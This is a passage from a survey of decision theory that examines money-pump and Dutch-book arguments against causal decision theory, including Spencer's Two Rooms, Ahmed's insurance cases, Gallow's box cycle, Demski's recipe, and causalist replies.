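An agent that enters Room 1 takes $35 when it could have guaranteed itself $40. Spencer counts this as exploitation, but does not think that being exploitable over a series of choices proves a theory false. The argument against CDT rests instead on a principle about which decisions a rational agent would rather face.

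A decision *guarantees* an amount if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it. A decision *forces* an amount if the agent knows that every option would yield it. Room 2 guarantees $40, because the envelope is there, and Room 1 forces $35. Spencer's Guaranteed Principle states that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees some amount to a decision that forces a smaller amount. (This is for agents who care only about money and value each dollar equally. Spencer also assumes that they know their values won't change and that they won't lose information.)

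The argument for the principle starts from the idea that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options. Suppose one decision offers only $35, another offers only $40, and a third offers the same $40 plus the two boxes. The third only adds options to the second, so a rational agent likes it at least as much. Since the agent prefers $40 to $35, it must also prefer the $40 with the boxes to the $35.

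The principle does not apply to people who expect to choose badly. Spencer imagines someone with a brain lesion that makes him pick one of the worst options whenever he faces a certain kind of decision. This person would be wise to avoid the decision by taking a smaller forced amount. A perfectly rational agent has no such worry, because it fully expects to choose one of the best options.

Spencer says that an agent *embodies* CDT if it knows that it always chooses an option CDT recommends. The argument then has two premises:

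1. If CDT is true, an agent that embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 2 to Room 1.
2. An agent that embodies CDT strictly prefers Room 1 to Room 2.

If CDT is true, a rational agent embodies it, and the Guaranteed Principle gives the first premise. The calculation above gives the second. No agent can strictly prefer each room to the other, so CDT is false. Spencer, like Oesterheld and Conitzer, places the mistake in the later choice. An agent that will take an empty box is right to prefer $35, but a rational agent would not take an empty box.

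### Can a causal decision theorist reject the principle?

Some one-boxers might reject the principle, which Spencer compares to causal dominance. Defenders of CDT accept causal dominance, so this reply doesn't help them. Nor can they appeal to the agent who, before being examined by the predictor, pays to give up the option of two-boxing. That agent prefers fewer options only because giving one up changes what the predictor puts in the box. Staying out of Room 2 has no effect on what the Frustrater has put there.

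Causal decision theorists have a better reply. They can question whether a perfectly rational agent has nothing to fear from its own later choices. Spencer assumes that if the agent will choose one of the best options in Room 2, it must be glad to go in. According to CDT, the best option in Room 2 is a box, and an agent outside the room can see that taking a box will probably leave it with nothing. So a causal decision theorist could hold that rational agents sometimes need protection from their own rational choices. This view is consistent, and it means that the Guaranteed Principle is not a premise both sides must accept. But the view is hard to believe of an agent that would accept a dollar to stay away from a free $40 when only its own choice would keep it from getting the money.

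A causal decision theorist might also say that the standard is too high for anyone to meet. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that, under the assumptions about belief that make such charges of inconsistency succeed, every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces similar problems. If so, choosing Room 1 would look no better, but it would be a weaker reason to give up CDT.

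At least one rival theory does fail a test of this kind. Dmitri Gallow's theory compares options by how good or bad the news of choosing them would be, and it recommends both two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and taking the envelope in the Frustrater. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer double the money in the boxes to $200, and Gallow's theory then recommends a box instead. They then let the agent choose between taking $40 at once and facing the doubled case, where the same $40 is still on offer.

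On Gallow's theory, facing the doubled case is worse news than taking the $40 if the agent thinks it might take a box in that case. With a perfect predictor and a 50% chance of taking a box, the difference is $20. Borchert and Spencer find this odd, because the agent knows exactly what is in the envelope and that it could still take the envelope.

### Does CDT really prefer Room 1?

The second premise depends on how CDT values entering Room 2. Suppose the agent at the door could choose a whole plan, such as "enter Room 2 and take box A". The values CDT assigns to the plans for A and B would add up to $100, so at least one plan would be worth $50 or more, and CDT would prefer that plan to Room 1. Spencer answers that such plans are not options, because the agent at the door can choose only a room. Even if they were options, the agent would satisfy the Guaranteed Principle by entering Room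 2 and taking a box that was probably empty.

The same figures make it hard to explain the preference for Room 1 as a conflict between an earlier and a later self. By CDT's own valuation of the plans, both selves would rather see any plan for Room 2 carried out than take the $35. Solomon instead proposes that a risk-averse version of CDT can recommend the envelope, and so can also recommend Room 2.

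A more technical reply concerns what it means to suppose that the agent enters Room 2. Some versions of CDT handle such suppositions by imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world where the agent does not perform the act to the most similar world or worlds where the agent does. If the agent enters Room 1 in some world and box A holds the $100, then box A still holds the $100 in the most similar worlds where the agent enters Room 2. It is less clear which box the agent takes in those worlds.

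On David Lewis's view, we divide the probability between the two choices in proportion to how likely each already was. If A holds the money, the Frustrater probably predicted B, so the agent probably takes B and gets nothing. The original calculation therefore doesn't change. A journal editor suggested to Spencer that one could instead divide the probability equally, so that the agent takes the full box half the time. Each world in which the agent was going to enter Room 1 then contributes $50 to the value of entering Room 2.

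With an almost perfect predictor, the value of Room 2 now depends on how confident the agent already is that it will go in. At 10% confidence, Room 2 is worth about 0.9 × $50 = $45, and the agent prefers it. At 50% confidence, it is worth about $25, and the agent prefers Room 1. So the second premise is no longer always true.

The equal split is hard to justify here, because the Frustrater predicted what the agent would do if it entered Room 2. If box A holds the money, the agent would almost certainly take B, and an equal split ignores that. But Spencer doesn't need to settle this, because at 30% confidence the two rooms are each worth $35. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, but the Guaranteed Principle requires it to strictly prefer Room 2.

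## Which other sequences of choices lead to a certain loss?

The buyer foresees that he will choose badly on Tuesday, so he pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale and loses $0.20 for certain. CDT agents can also make choices that guarantee a loss when nobody sells them a chance to cancel. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed gets this result by following a Newcomb choice with a bet on the predictor. J. Dmitri Gallow gets nearly the same result by offering to exchange one box for another, and Abram Demski gives a general recipe for turning disagreements between causal and evidential expectations into losing bets.

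### Newcomb Insurance

In Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance, the transparent box is empty. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that it would take both. Before anyone opens the box, the agent must bet on her. It can bet that she was right, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that she was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25. The agent knows from the start that the bet is coming, and the predictor has made no forecast about it. Neal gives the totals:

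| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Two of these plans pay the same regardless of the prediction, which explains the word "insurance". Ahmed points out that a CDT agent can end up with the $25 plan when the $75 plan was available. Two-boxers often object that one-boxers could have done better whatever the predictor did, and the same objection applies to a CDT agent here.

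Because $25 is still a gain, Spencer changes the amounts so that the bad plan loses money. The transparent box now holds $10. The opaque box holds $50 if the predictor predicted one-boxing, and otherwise a $50 debt that whoever takes the box must repay. The bets stay the same.

| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Take one box, bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
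| Take both, bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both, bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

Suppose the predictor is 90% accurate whichever choice the agent makes. A CDT agent works backwards from the bet:

1. When it comes to bet, it will think there is a 90% chance that she foresaw its choice of boxes. Betting that she was right is then worth 0.9 × $25 − 0.1 × $75 = $15, and betting that she was wrong is worth −$15. It will bet that she was right, as EDT would also recommend. The same holds at any accuracy above 75%.
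2. The agent knows this in advance, so it cannot count on carrying out either plan that bets against her. That removes the plan with the guaranteed $25.
3. Taking both boxes will therefore leave it with −$15, whatever she predicted.
4. Taking one box will leave it with $75 or −$125. If p is its probability that she predicted one box, CDT values this at 75p − 125(1 − p), or 200p − 125 dollars.
5. If the agent is evenly unsure what she predicted, p is 0.5 and taking one box is worth −$25. That is worse than −$15, so it takes both boxes and loses $15 for certain.

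The agent's choices depend on its starting beliefs. Taking one box is worth more than −$15 once p is above 0.55, so an agent that is 60% confident she predicted one box takes one box and bets that she was right. Once it has taken the box, it expects to make 0.9 × $75 − 0.1 × $125 = $55. EDT recommends taking one box and making this bet whatever the agent's starting beliefs, because it uses the 90% chance that she predicted correctly from the outset.

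Further deliberation doesn't help the unlucky agent. As it becomes sure of taking both boxes, p falls to 0.1 and the value of taking one box falls to −$105. An agent that becomes sure of taking one box sees p rise to 0.9 and is just as satisfied with its choice. Leaning toward either choice makes that choice look better, whereas in the adversarial offer it makes the choice look worse. As a result, two agents with the same theory and the same evidence about the predictor can end up $70 apart on average because they began with different hunches. Neal describes the same pattern in Ahmed's original case, where the dividing line is 50%, though he argues that no ordinary method of prediction could produce the case.

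Spencer explains the loss by treating the agent before and after it takes the boxes as two players in a game. In each cell below, the first number is the value of the pair of choices to the earlier self, who considers each prediction equally likely. The second is its value to the later self, who has taken the choice of boxes into account.

| | Later self bets she was right | Later self bets she was wrong |
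|---|---|---|
| Earlier self takes one box | −$25, $55 | $25, $25 |
| Earlier self takes both | −$15, −$15 | $35, −$45 |

The earlier self does better by taking both boxes, whichever bet follows, and the later self does better by betting on the predictor, whichever boxes the earlier self took. Together they lose $15, although both would rather have the $25. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Spencer rejects CDT on other grounds but thinks both selves choose rationally.

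The agent in this game must take boxes and must bet, so it gives up a sure $25 rather than the money it started with. If it could pay to leave before the game began, an agent that knew it would take both boxes would pay up to $15. It would then be paying to leave a game in which it could have guaranteed itself $25, much like the agent who avoids the $40 envelope in Two Rooms.

### A version with a free exit

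Ahmed's companion case, Psycho Insurance, does let the agent walk away. Schwarz works through its payoffs in *A dutch book against CDT?*. The agent may press a button, which costs $1 if the predictor foresaw it and earns $1 if she didn't. The agent may then bet that the predictor was right, which wins $0.50 if she was and loses $1.50 if she wasn't.

| Plan | She predicted pressing | She predicted not pressing |
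|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, no bet | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Don't press, no bet | $0 | $0 |

If the predictor is more than 75% accurate, the agent knows it will accept the bet, so pressing means a certain loss of $0.50. If p is the agent's probability that the predictor predicted pressing, not pressing is worth 0.5 − 2p dollars, which is less than −$0.50 whenever p is above one half. An agent that starts out 70% confident that the predictor predicted pressing therefore presses, bets and loses $0.50, when it could have kept its money by doing nothing. Ahmed calls this a diachronic Dutch book.

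Schwarz replies that the agent should abandon the 70% as it deliberates. An agent that settled on not pressing would become confident that the predictor had foreseen this, and would expect to gain about $0.50. Not pressing is therefore a stable choice, and a better one than pressing. An agent never takes the sure loss if its version of CDT requires the best stable choice, but it might if its version permits any stable choice.

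He also suggests that pressing may not be stable. Suppose an agent is sure that it will press and that the predictor foresaw this. If it left the button alone but still believed that she had predicted pressing, it would think her mistaken, decline the bet and break even, which is better than losing $0.50. The same reasoning would help the agent in Spencer's game, who could take one box, bet against the predictor and collect $25.

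Schwarz says only that this is defensible, and it is a lot to accept. An agent that trusts a predictor with a 90% record, and then makes a choice it didn't expect to make, should suspect that the predictor foresaw that choice. Spencer builds this suspicion into the game by assuming that the agent's later self updates on what its earlier self did.

### Gallow's cycle of boxes

The insurance cases guarantee a loss only for agents with particular starting beliefs. Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle* describes an exchange that CDT recommends regardless of what the agent believes about its own choice.

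An agent will end up with one of three boxes, A, B or C, and a predictor has forecast which one. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next box in the order A, B, C, A, and put an invoice for $100 in the remaining box. She is 80% accurate, and her mistakes are split evenly between the other two boxes. The agent names a box to an assistant, who then offers to switch it for the next one for $60. The agent knows in advance that the assistant will make this offer once, whichever box the agent names.

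| Plan | She predicted A | She predicted B | She predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A and keep it | $0 | −$100 | $100 |
| Name C, pay for A | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |
| Name B and keep it | $100 | $0 | −$100 |
| Name A, pay for B | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Name C and keep it | −$100 | $100 | $0 |
| Name B, pay for C | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |

Suppose the agent has named A. It can now keep A or pay $60 for B, and C is off the menu. If the predictor forecast A, then A is empty and B holds $100. If she forecast B, then A holds the bill and B is empty. B is $100 better in both cases. It is worse, by $200, only if she forecast C. But the agent can no longer end up with C, so that forecast would be a mistake, and the chance of it is 10% whatever the agent does. On average, B is therefore worth

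0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70

more than A, and CDT recommends paying $60 for it.

In Gallow's own calculation, a is the agent's probability of keeping A. Keeping A is worth 70a − 70 dollars, and switching is worth 70a − 60 dollars. Switching is worth $10 more for every value of a, so the agent's preference doesn't change as it deliberates. By the same reasoning, the agent will pay to exchange B for C, or C for A.

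These preferences form a cycle, like the job candidate's. But looking ahead doesn't protect the agent here, because the same offer follows every first choice and the agent knows it will accept.

The agent pays $60 for a box that has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of holding the bill for $100. It therefore usually loses $60, but sometimes gains $40 or loses $160, for an average loss of $60. An agent that follows EDT keeps the box it named and breaks even on average.

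The loss is certain only if the predictor is never wrong. In a comment on Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Gallow calculates that in this case keeping the box is worth 100x − 100 dollars and switching is worth 100x − 60, where x is the agent's probability of keeping the box. The agent pays to switch, finds the new box empty and is $60 poorer every time. With a less accurate predictor, the agent still certainly does $60 worse than it could have, because it could have named the box it ends up with at the start and kept it, as each pair of rows in the table shows.

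The agent will pay the $60 fee only if the predictor is fairly accurate. If her accuracy is r and her mistakes are evenly split, CDT values the next box at 150r − 50 dollars more than the one the agent has, which exceeds $60 when r is above about 73%. With a small enough fee, she only has to do better than guessing, which would give an accuracy of one third.

Gallow also has a version with no assistant, in which the agent pays $60 just to change the order of its options. If it doesn't pay, it can take A or go on to choose between B and C. If it pays, it can take B or go on to choose between A and C. A CDT agent prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. Without paying, it would take A, because turning A down would lead it to choose C. After paying, it would take B, because turning B down would lead it to choose A. So it pays $60 to get B instead of A, the same trade it made with the assistant. It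 could have had B for free by turning down A and then choosing B.

Defenders of CDT find this case harder to answer than the adversarial offer. Schwarz holds that no purchase in that offer is a stable choice. Here he accepts that switching is stable and that CDT recommends paying the $60, though he finds this odd. He points out that the predictor must be able to foresee which box the agent names, even though the three boxes are alike and the agent has no reason to name one over another. If the predictor couldn't do this, all three forecasts would be equally likely, the boxes would be worth the same on average, and CDT would recommend keeping the money.

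He also disputes what the agent gives up by switching. Suppose a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would name A and pay for B, so she put the bill in A. If the agent refused to switch at the last moment, it would lose $100 instead of $60. People who name A, refuse to switch and break even do so because she expected them to refuse and left A empty. Schwarz compares this with Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers complain that the predictor gave them less to choose from. The comparison is fair for the second choice alone, but it doesn't justify losing the $60, because the agent could have named B, with the same contents in the same boxes, and kept the money.

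### Demski's recipe

Ahmed and Gallow each constructed a particular game, whereas Demski wanted to show that someone could exploit an agent wherever its causal expectation for an act differed from its evidential one. His first attempt, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, added a second trade to the side bet in Damascus. The side bet costs the man 1 unit of utility and returns 3 if he survives. Just after he has chosen, a bookmaker offers him half a unit for a promise to hand over 3 if he survives. He now expects to die, so he accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, and he loses half a unit whether he lives or dies.

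Oesterheld and Conitzer's refund failed because a buyer who foresaw it would not buy. Demski avoids this problem by having the bookmaker make the second offer whether or not the man took the first. Foreseeing the second offer then gives him no reason to turn down the first.

A reader objected that the scheme would not work in general. In the reader's example, an agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its circuits, which would lower its payoff by a further 1,000. Its causal expectation for going right is about −10, while its conditional expectation is about −1,010. A bookmaker could exploit this difference with a bet made at the moment of choice only by making going right attractive. But then going right would no longer be a sign of a cosmic ray, and the difference would disappear.

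Demski answered by placing the first bet before the decision, and his revised argument keeps that order. It needs the assumption that the agent gives the act a probability above zero just before deciding. Let a be the act, P(a) its probability, c its causal expectation and e its conditional expectation, with c higher than e. U is the utility the agent actually gets from the original decision.

1. Before the decision, a bookmaker offers a bet that pays c − U if the agent does a, and is void otherwise. The agent is still forecasting its act, so it expects U to be e if it does a. The bet is worth P(a) × (c − e), which is more than zero, and the agent will buy it for any smaller price. Call the price 2d.
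2. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for d.
3. If the agent is considering a, it now uses its causal expectation. It expects U to be c, so the bet looks worthless and selling it for d looks better.
4. If the agent is considering some other act, the bet will be void, so it prefers to sell then too.
5. Whatever it does, it has paid 2d and got back d.

If e is higher than c, the bet pays U − c and the rest is the same.

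Death in Damascus again provides an example, with survival worth 100, death worth 0, and an appointment book that is never wrong. The man thinks he is 50% likely to go to Aleppo. His causal expectation for going there is 50, and his conditional expectation is 0. Before he decides, he would therefore pay up to 0.5 × 50 = 25 for a bet that pays 50 minus his utility if he goes to Aleppo. Suppose he pays 20. When he makes his choice, he uses CDT to value the bet, with an even chance of surviving in Aleppo. Its expected value is then 0, so he sells it back for 10, losing 10 units whichever city he chooses.

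If only someone who holds the bet can sell it, a man who foresees the sale will not buy, as with the refund. As in Demski's first version, the bookmaker can solve this by offering 10 units to anyone who agrees to pay out on such a bet, whether or not he already holds one. The man can foresee that he will accept, and that this will cost him 15 units on average if he has no bet to cover it. He therefore has good reason to buy the bet for 20 beforehand, and he is again certain to lose 10, which he could have avoided by refusing both offers.

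The bookmaker needs to know only c, e and P(a), all of which the agent knows too, so the scheme satisfies Gustafsson's rule against exploiting people who know less. Demski concludes that an agent is safe only if its causal and conditional expectations agree for every act it might perform. He doesn't regard this as an argument for EDT, because an agent could still choose by causal expectations if it had an account of causation on which they matched the conditional ones, though CDT as usually understood has no such account.

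### Objections to the recipe

Much of the discussion of Demski's argument concerned his assumption that the agent gives every available act a probability above zero. An agent that knows its theory and its situation can often work out what it will do, and every other act then has a probability of zero. In Newcomb's problem, if a CDT agent is certain it will take both boxes, its causal and conditional expectations for doing so are equal. They differ only for taking one box, which it is certain not to do, so the bookmaker can't exploit the difference. Demski accepts this but replies that real agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should be a good guide for those who are unsure. In Death in Damascus, a man who follows CDT also can't become certain that he will go to either city.

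Another reader asked where the uncertainty comes from. AI researchers sometimes make a learning system try each act at random a small fraction of the time. Such a system would sell its bet back as part of the act it prefers. But it performs the act a only by accident, and then it hasn't sold the bet and collects the payout, so it doesn't lose in every case. Demski grants that this agent escapes, but says that CDT still recommends the losing trades to it. This result is weaker than a Dutch book, because a bookmaker would not make a certain profit from such an agent.

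The uncertainty might instead come from something the agent expects to learn before it acts. Its expectations may then change, so the contract has to specify whether it refers to the earlier or the later ones. If the contract refers to the earlier ones, the agent may not want to sell later. If it refers to the later ones, the same reader argued, the agent won't buy, because it will see that the bet can pay only if the agent does something it then considers a mistake.

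Readers also worried that holding a bet on an act might change how likely the agent is to perform it. Demski suggests making the bets very small, since a thousandth of the stakes would still produce a certain loss, but concedes that this is not fully convincing. The loss is already limited by P(a) × (c − e), so an agent can be badly wrong about an act it is very unlikely to perform and still lose little. His argument is strongest in cases like Death in Damascus, where CDT itself keeps the agent unsure which act it will perform, and the two expectations for each act are far apart.

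*A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) derives a Dutch book against CDT without using a predictor. It relies on Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about what someone should believe on waking if they may have forgotten an earlier awakening. The table below compares the schemes that do use a predictor, starting with the two from Oesterheld and Conitzer.

| Scheme | What is predicted | Accuracy needed | What the CDT agent gets | What refusing would have paid |
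|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Offer | Which box the buyer will buy, if any | Above 67% with a $3 prize; above 50% with a smaller one | −$0.25 on average at 75% accuracy | $0 |
| Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out | The same | Above 73% for the $0.20 fee; above 50% with a smaller prize and fee | −$0.20 for certain | $0, by refusing to pay and then declining both boxes |
| Newcomb Insurance | One box or both | Above 75% | $25 for certain, if it thinks she probably predicted both | No refusal allowed; another plan guaranteed $75 |
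| Spencer's variant | One box or both | Above 75% | −$15 for certain, if it is less than 55% confident that she predicted one box | No refusal allowed; another plan guaranteed $25 |
| Psycho Insurance | Whether the agent will press | Above 75% | −$0.50 for certain, if it thinks she probably predicted pressing | $0 |
| Gallow's exchange | Which box the agent will end up with | Above 73% for the $60 fee; perfect for a certain loss | −$60 on average | $60 more, by naming the final box first and keeping it |
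| Demski's recipe, in Damascus | Which city the man will go to | Above 50%, with smaller bets at lower accuracy | −10 units for certain, with a perfect predictor and the prices above | 0, by refusing both offers |

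## Does it matter whether the loss is certain or only expected?

A buyer in the adversarial offer loses $0.25 on average, but a causal decision theorist can object to how we calculate that average. The calculation uses the probability that a box holds money *given that the buyer chooses it*, which CDT does not use to value a purchase. So anyone who argues against buying because of this expected loss seems to assume that EDT is right.

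One version of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument has two premises, that one-boxing has the higher expected return and that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. Wells objects that an option's expected return just is its evidential expected value, so the second premise is what the causalist denies. Oesterheld and Conitzer concede something similar about their own case, saying that a sure loss is arguably more convincing than an expected one because the two sides disagree about what "expectation" means.

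### The buyer's own forecast

The CDT buyer also accepts the figure of −$0.25, and he doesn't need EDT to reach it, which weakens the charge of circularity. He accepts it the day before the sale, which is why he would pay $0.20 to avoid the sale, and again as soon as he has paid his dollar. CDT has him set it aside only while he is choosing. He and the evidentialist therefore agree about how much he will lose on average, but disagree about whether that is a reason not to buy.

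This answers only half of the charge, because agreeing about the loss doesn't make the purchase irrational. The buyer would also regret declining, since he would then think each box had been worth more than its price. To show that the purchase is irrational, the evidentialist needs a further principle, which is plausible but not part of CDT: a rational agent doesn't choose an option he will value at less than zero after choosing it when he could have chosen one he would then value at zero.

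### A thousand purchases

No buyer loses exactly $0.25 on a single purchase, but the average becomes a better guide to actual losses over many purchases if the seller's mistakes are independent. The average total loss then grows in proportion to the number of purchases, while the standard deviation (the typical spread around that average) grows only with the square root of that number. For one purchase, the standard deviation is $3 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about $1.30.

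| Purchases | Average total loss | Standard deviation | Chance of coming out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.25 | $1.30 | 25% |
| 10 | $2.50 | $4.11 | 22% |
| 100 | $25 | $13 | 3% |
| 1,000 | $250 | $41 | less than 1 in 100 million |

The buyer would have to find money in at least 334 boxes to make a profit after a thousand purchases, but he expects to find it in only 250. Causalists and evidentialists both predict that he will lose money. Wells thinks the "why ain'cha rich?" argument works better as a claim about how much people actually win on average, which then needs an explanation. The causalist may still offer a different explanation, such as unequal opportunities.

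But repetition can also change the decision. If the seller bases tomorrow's prediction on what the buyer does today, refusing today might lead her to fill both boxes tomorrow, so CDT could recommend refusing. Wells avoids this by stipulating that the agent forgets each round and always believes the decision is a one-off. We could instead imagine a thousand different buyers. They would almost certainly lose money as a group, but about 250 of them would each come out $2 ahead, so the loss would be no more certain for any one buyer.

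What would a single buyer learn if he did remember? Suppose that the seller ignores earlier rounds when she makes her predictions, and that she lets him look in both boxes after each sale. If he buys each box half the time, his record for B1 will look roughly like this:

| | Rounds | Rounds in which B1 held $3 |
|---|---|---|
| He bought B1 | 500 | 125 |
| He bought B2 | 500 | 437 |
| All rounds | 1,000 | 562 |

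B1 held money in 25% of the rounds in which he bought it and in 56% of all rounds, as he expected before he started. Under CDT, he uses the 56%, so on the next round he values B1 at about $0.69, as he did on the first. He has no reason to change his mind based on the record. He is right that buying a box never emptied it, but he can't blame the loss on bad luck, and he can predict that he will lose about another $250 over the next thousand rounds.

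### A certain loss from one choice

The two-stage schemes make the loss certain by adding another choice, so a causalist can question whether a theory should be judged by how choices at different times fit together. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that such cases call for caution, but point out that someone who sets them all aside must still deal with the original offer, which involves only one choice.

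The original offer also produces a sure loss if the seller is never wrong, because CDT recommends buying however accurate she is. Buying B1 and finding $3 in it is unlikely when she is right 75% of the time, but the buyer regards it as impossible when she can't be wrong, and CDT still counts the $2 gain. Solomon, in *Causal decision theory's predetermination problem*, finds a similar difficulty wherever an agent's choices might be predetermined. The reasoning that supports two-boxing gives some probability to inconsistent combinations of act and state, and we cannot assign these a sensible utility.

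A causalist would gain little by arguing that CDT gives no advice, and therefore no bad advice, about an infallible seller. If the seller made one mistake in a million, every combination of prediction and choice would be possible. CDT would then recommend buying, even though the buyer would still be almost certain to lose.

### Betting on the Past

Ahmed's Betting on the Past produces a sure loss without any predictor. The agent is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic, meaning that the past and the laws together settle everything that happens, including his choices. He is also certain that he can't influence the past or the laws. He must either raise his arm or leave it down, and each act is a bet on a proposition P. P states that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that he leaves his arm down. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*,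 sets out the payoffs:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Leave it down | $1 | −$10 |

If p is the agent's probability for P, CDT values raising his arm at 11p − 1 dollars and leaving it down at 11p − 10. Raising it is worth $9 more whatever p is, so it causally dominates. But P is true exactly when he leaves his arm down, so he is certain to lose $1 if he raises it and to win $1 if he doesn't. He can never win or lose the $10. Ahmed's *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past* concludes that this refutes CDT, because CDT prefers a bet the agent is certain to lose to one he is certain to win.

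A two-boxer may find the case less alarming, since the agent loses money only because he has to play. The payoffs are those of a Newcomb problem with $11 in the opaque box, $9 in the transparent one and a compulsory entry fee of $10. Leaving the arm down corresponds to one-boxing, which pays $11 − $10 = $1. Raising it corresponds to two-boxing, which pays $9 − $10 = −$1.

Letting him decline both bets would protect him. P would then have to be the proposition that the past and the laws guarantee that he takes the second bet. Once he was sure of declining, he would think P false and value the better bet at −$1, so CDT would permit him to decline. Betting on the Past is therefore not a voluntary loss in Oesterheld and Conitzer's sense.

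We can make the loss voluntary by combining the bet on the past and the laws with the adversarial offer. Suppose a seller offers two tickets at $1 each, and the customer may buy one or neither. Each ticket pays $3 if the past and the laws guaranteed that he would not buy that ticket. They can't guarantee that he buys both, so, as with the boxes, CDT expects a net gain of at least $0.50 from at least one ticket. But any ticket he buys pays nothing, so he loses a dollar he could have kept. This loss is certain, and it requires only one choice and no predictor.

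### How causalists reply

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* offers a way to defend CDT's advice in Betting on the Past, though it does not discuss that case. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent must take one of two boxes and is certain that a predictor is accurate. The predictor put $100 in each box if she foresaw that the agent would take the left one, and $10 in each if she foresaw the right. An evidentialist would pay up to $90 to take the left box. But both boxes hold the same amount, so a friend who could see inside would think this a waste of money. Gallow thinks that we confuse control over what we will believe about the money with control over the money itself, and that we should instead ask how the choice looks to an onlooker who already knows the facts.

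In Betting on the Past, the onlooker's view favours CDT. If P is true, raising the arm would pay $10 instead of $1, and if P is false, it loses $1 instead of $10. But an onlooker who knows that P is true also knows that the past and the laws rule out raising the arm, so it is odd for him to wish that his friend would raise his arm.

The buyer in the adversarial offer also fails this test. When he buys an empty box, an onlooker can see that he has picked the worst of his three options. Gallow accepts that CDT has a problem in cases like Death in Damascus, where it advises against whatever the agent expects to do.

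In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, a reply to Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Fusco suggests treating deterministic laws as an extremely accurate predictor. Elga's paper combines two problems. In one, an agent who believes a theory of the laws bets for or against it. In the other, she faces a Newcomb problem in which the past and those laws together replace the prediction. Elga proves that if she rules out certain combinations of past, laws and act, no single set of probabilities can make it right both to bet on the theory and to two-box.

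Fusco answers that the agent's probabilities may change before she acts, because the prizes on offer affect what she expects to do. Suppose a woman in Hoboken is 75% confident that she will stay there rather than take the bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he foresaw that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he foresaw that she would go. If she is certain he was right, the expected value under CDT is $7.50 for staying and $3.75 for going. So she leans towards staying, which makes her more confident that the money is in Hoboken.

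In a separate problem, she has already received $20 if the predictor foresaw that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever the prediction was. Going is therefore worth $5 more than staying under either prediction, so she becomes confident that she will go. She starts both problems with the same beliefs, but her beliefs differ by the time she acts. If she faces both problems at once, staying pays $30 if the predictor foresaw that she would stay and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would go, while going pays $25 or $20 respectively. Neither choice dominates, so CDT's commitment to two-boxing doesn't settle what she should do.

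Fusco's reply addresses the charge that CDT can't give both of Elga's answers. The reply doesn't prevent the loss in Betting on the Past, where raising the arm is worth $9 more at every value of p. If the laws are just another predictor, a committed two-boxer will accept that loss for the same reason he accepts an empty opaque box.

Other replies concern what would have been different if the agent had chosen differently. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers an agent who is certain that the universe began in a particular state. One bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, while another pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. The first is plainly better. But if a different choice would have required a different beginning, the second is always $1 better according to CDT. An agent who takes the first bet expects $10 and thinks the second would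 have paid $11. An agent who takes the second expects $1 and thinks the first would have paid nothing.

Gallow proposes that neither the past nor the laws would have been different if the agent had chosen differently, which makes CDT recommend the first bet. Schwarz notes in *Decision-making under determinism* that we can't hold both fixed and vary the choice, because the past and the laws together entail the choice. Gallow accepts that the proposal therefore requires denying that whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true. But the proposal doesn't help with Ahmed's original bets. If the agent's choice makes no difference to the past or the laws, it makes no difference to P, so CDT still recommends raising the arm.

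One can also deny that the agent has a genuine decision to make. In *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, McNamara reports the argument that nobody facing such a case can see herself as free, but disagrees. McNamara's simpler example is a bet that wins $1 if the past and the laws determine that you accept it and loses $1 if they don't. Accepting is like taking free money, but CDT values it at 2p − 1 dollars, where p is your probability that you are bound to accept. CDT therefore recommends declining to anyone who expects to decline.

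Kment thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT but agrees with Ahmed about the arm case. He proposes using EDT on the assumption that facts beyond the agent's influence determine the act, and CDT on the assumption that they don't. He does not claim that this solves cases like Spencer and Wells's Frustrater. So a causalist could have a good answer to Betting on the Past but none to the adversarial offer.

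### Does the bookmaker know too much?

In a genuine Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, so Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outside predictor fill the boxes. One might reply that this only moves the extra knowledge from the seller to the predictor. The buyer would certainly profit from knowing the prediction. If he learned that the predictor had predicted he would buy B1, he would buy B2 and gain $2.

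But the buyer has all the evidence he needs to infer that the box he is about to choose is probably empty, and CDT stops him from using that inference to choose. This makes him different from someone who bets on a race that the bookmaker has already watched, who has no way to work out the result. In the ticket version, nobody has any private information. The seller hasn't studied the customer, and she learns what the past guaranteed only by watching what he does.

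### What certainty costs

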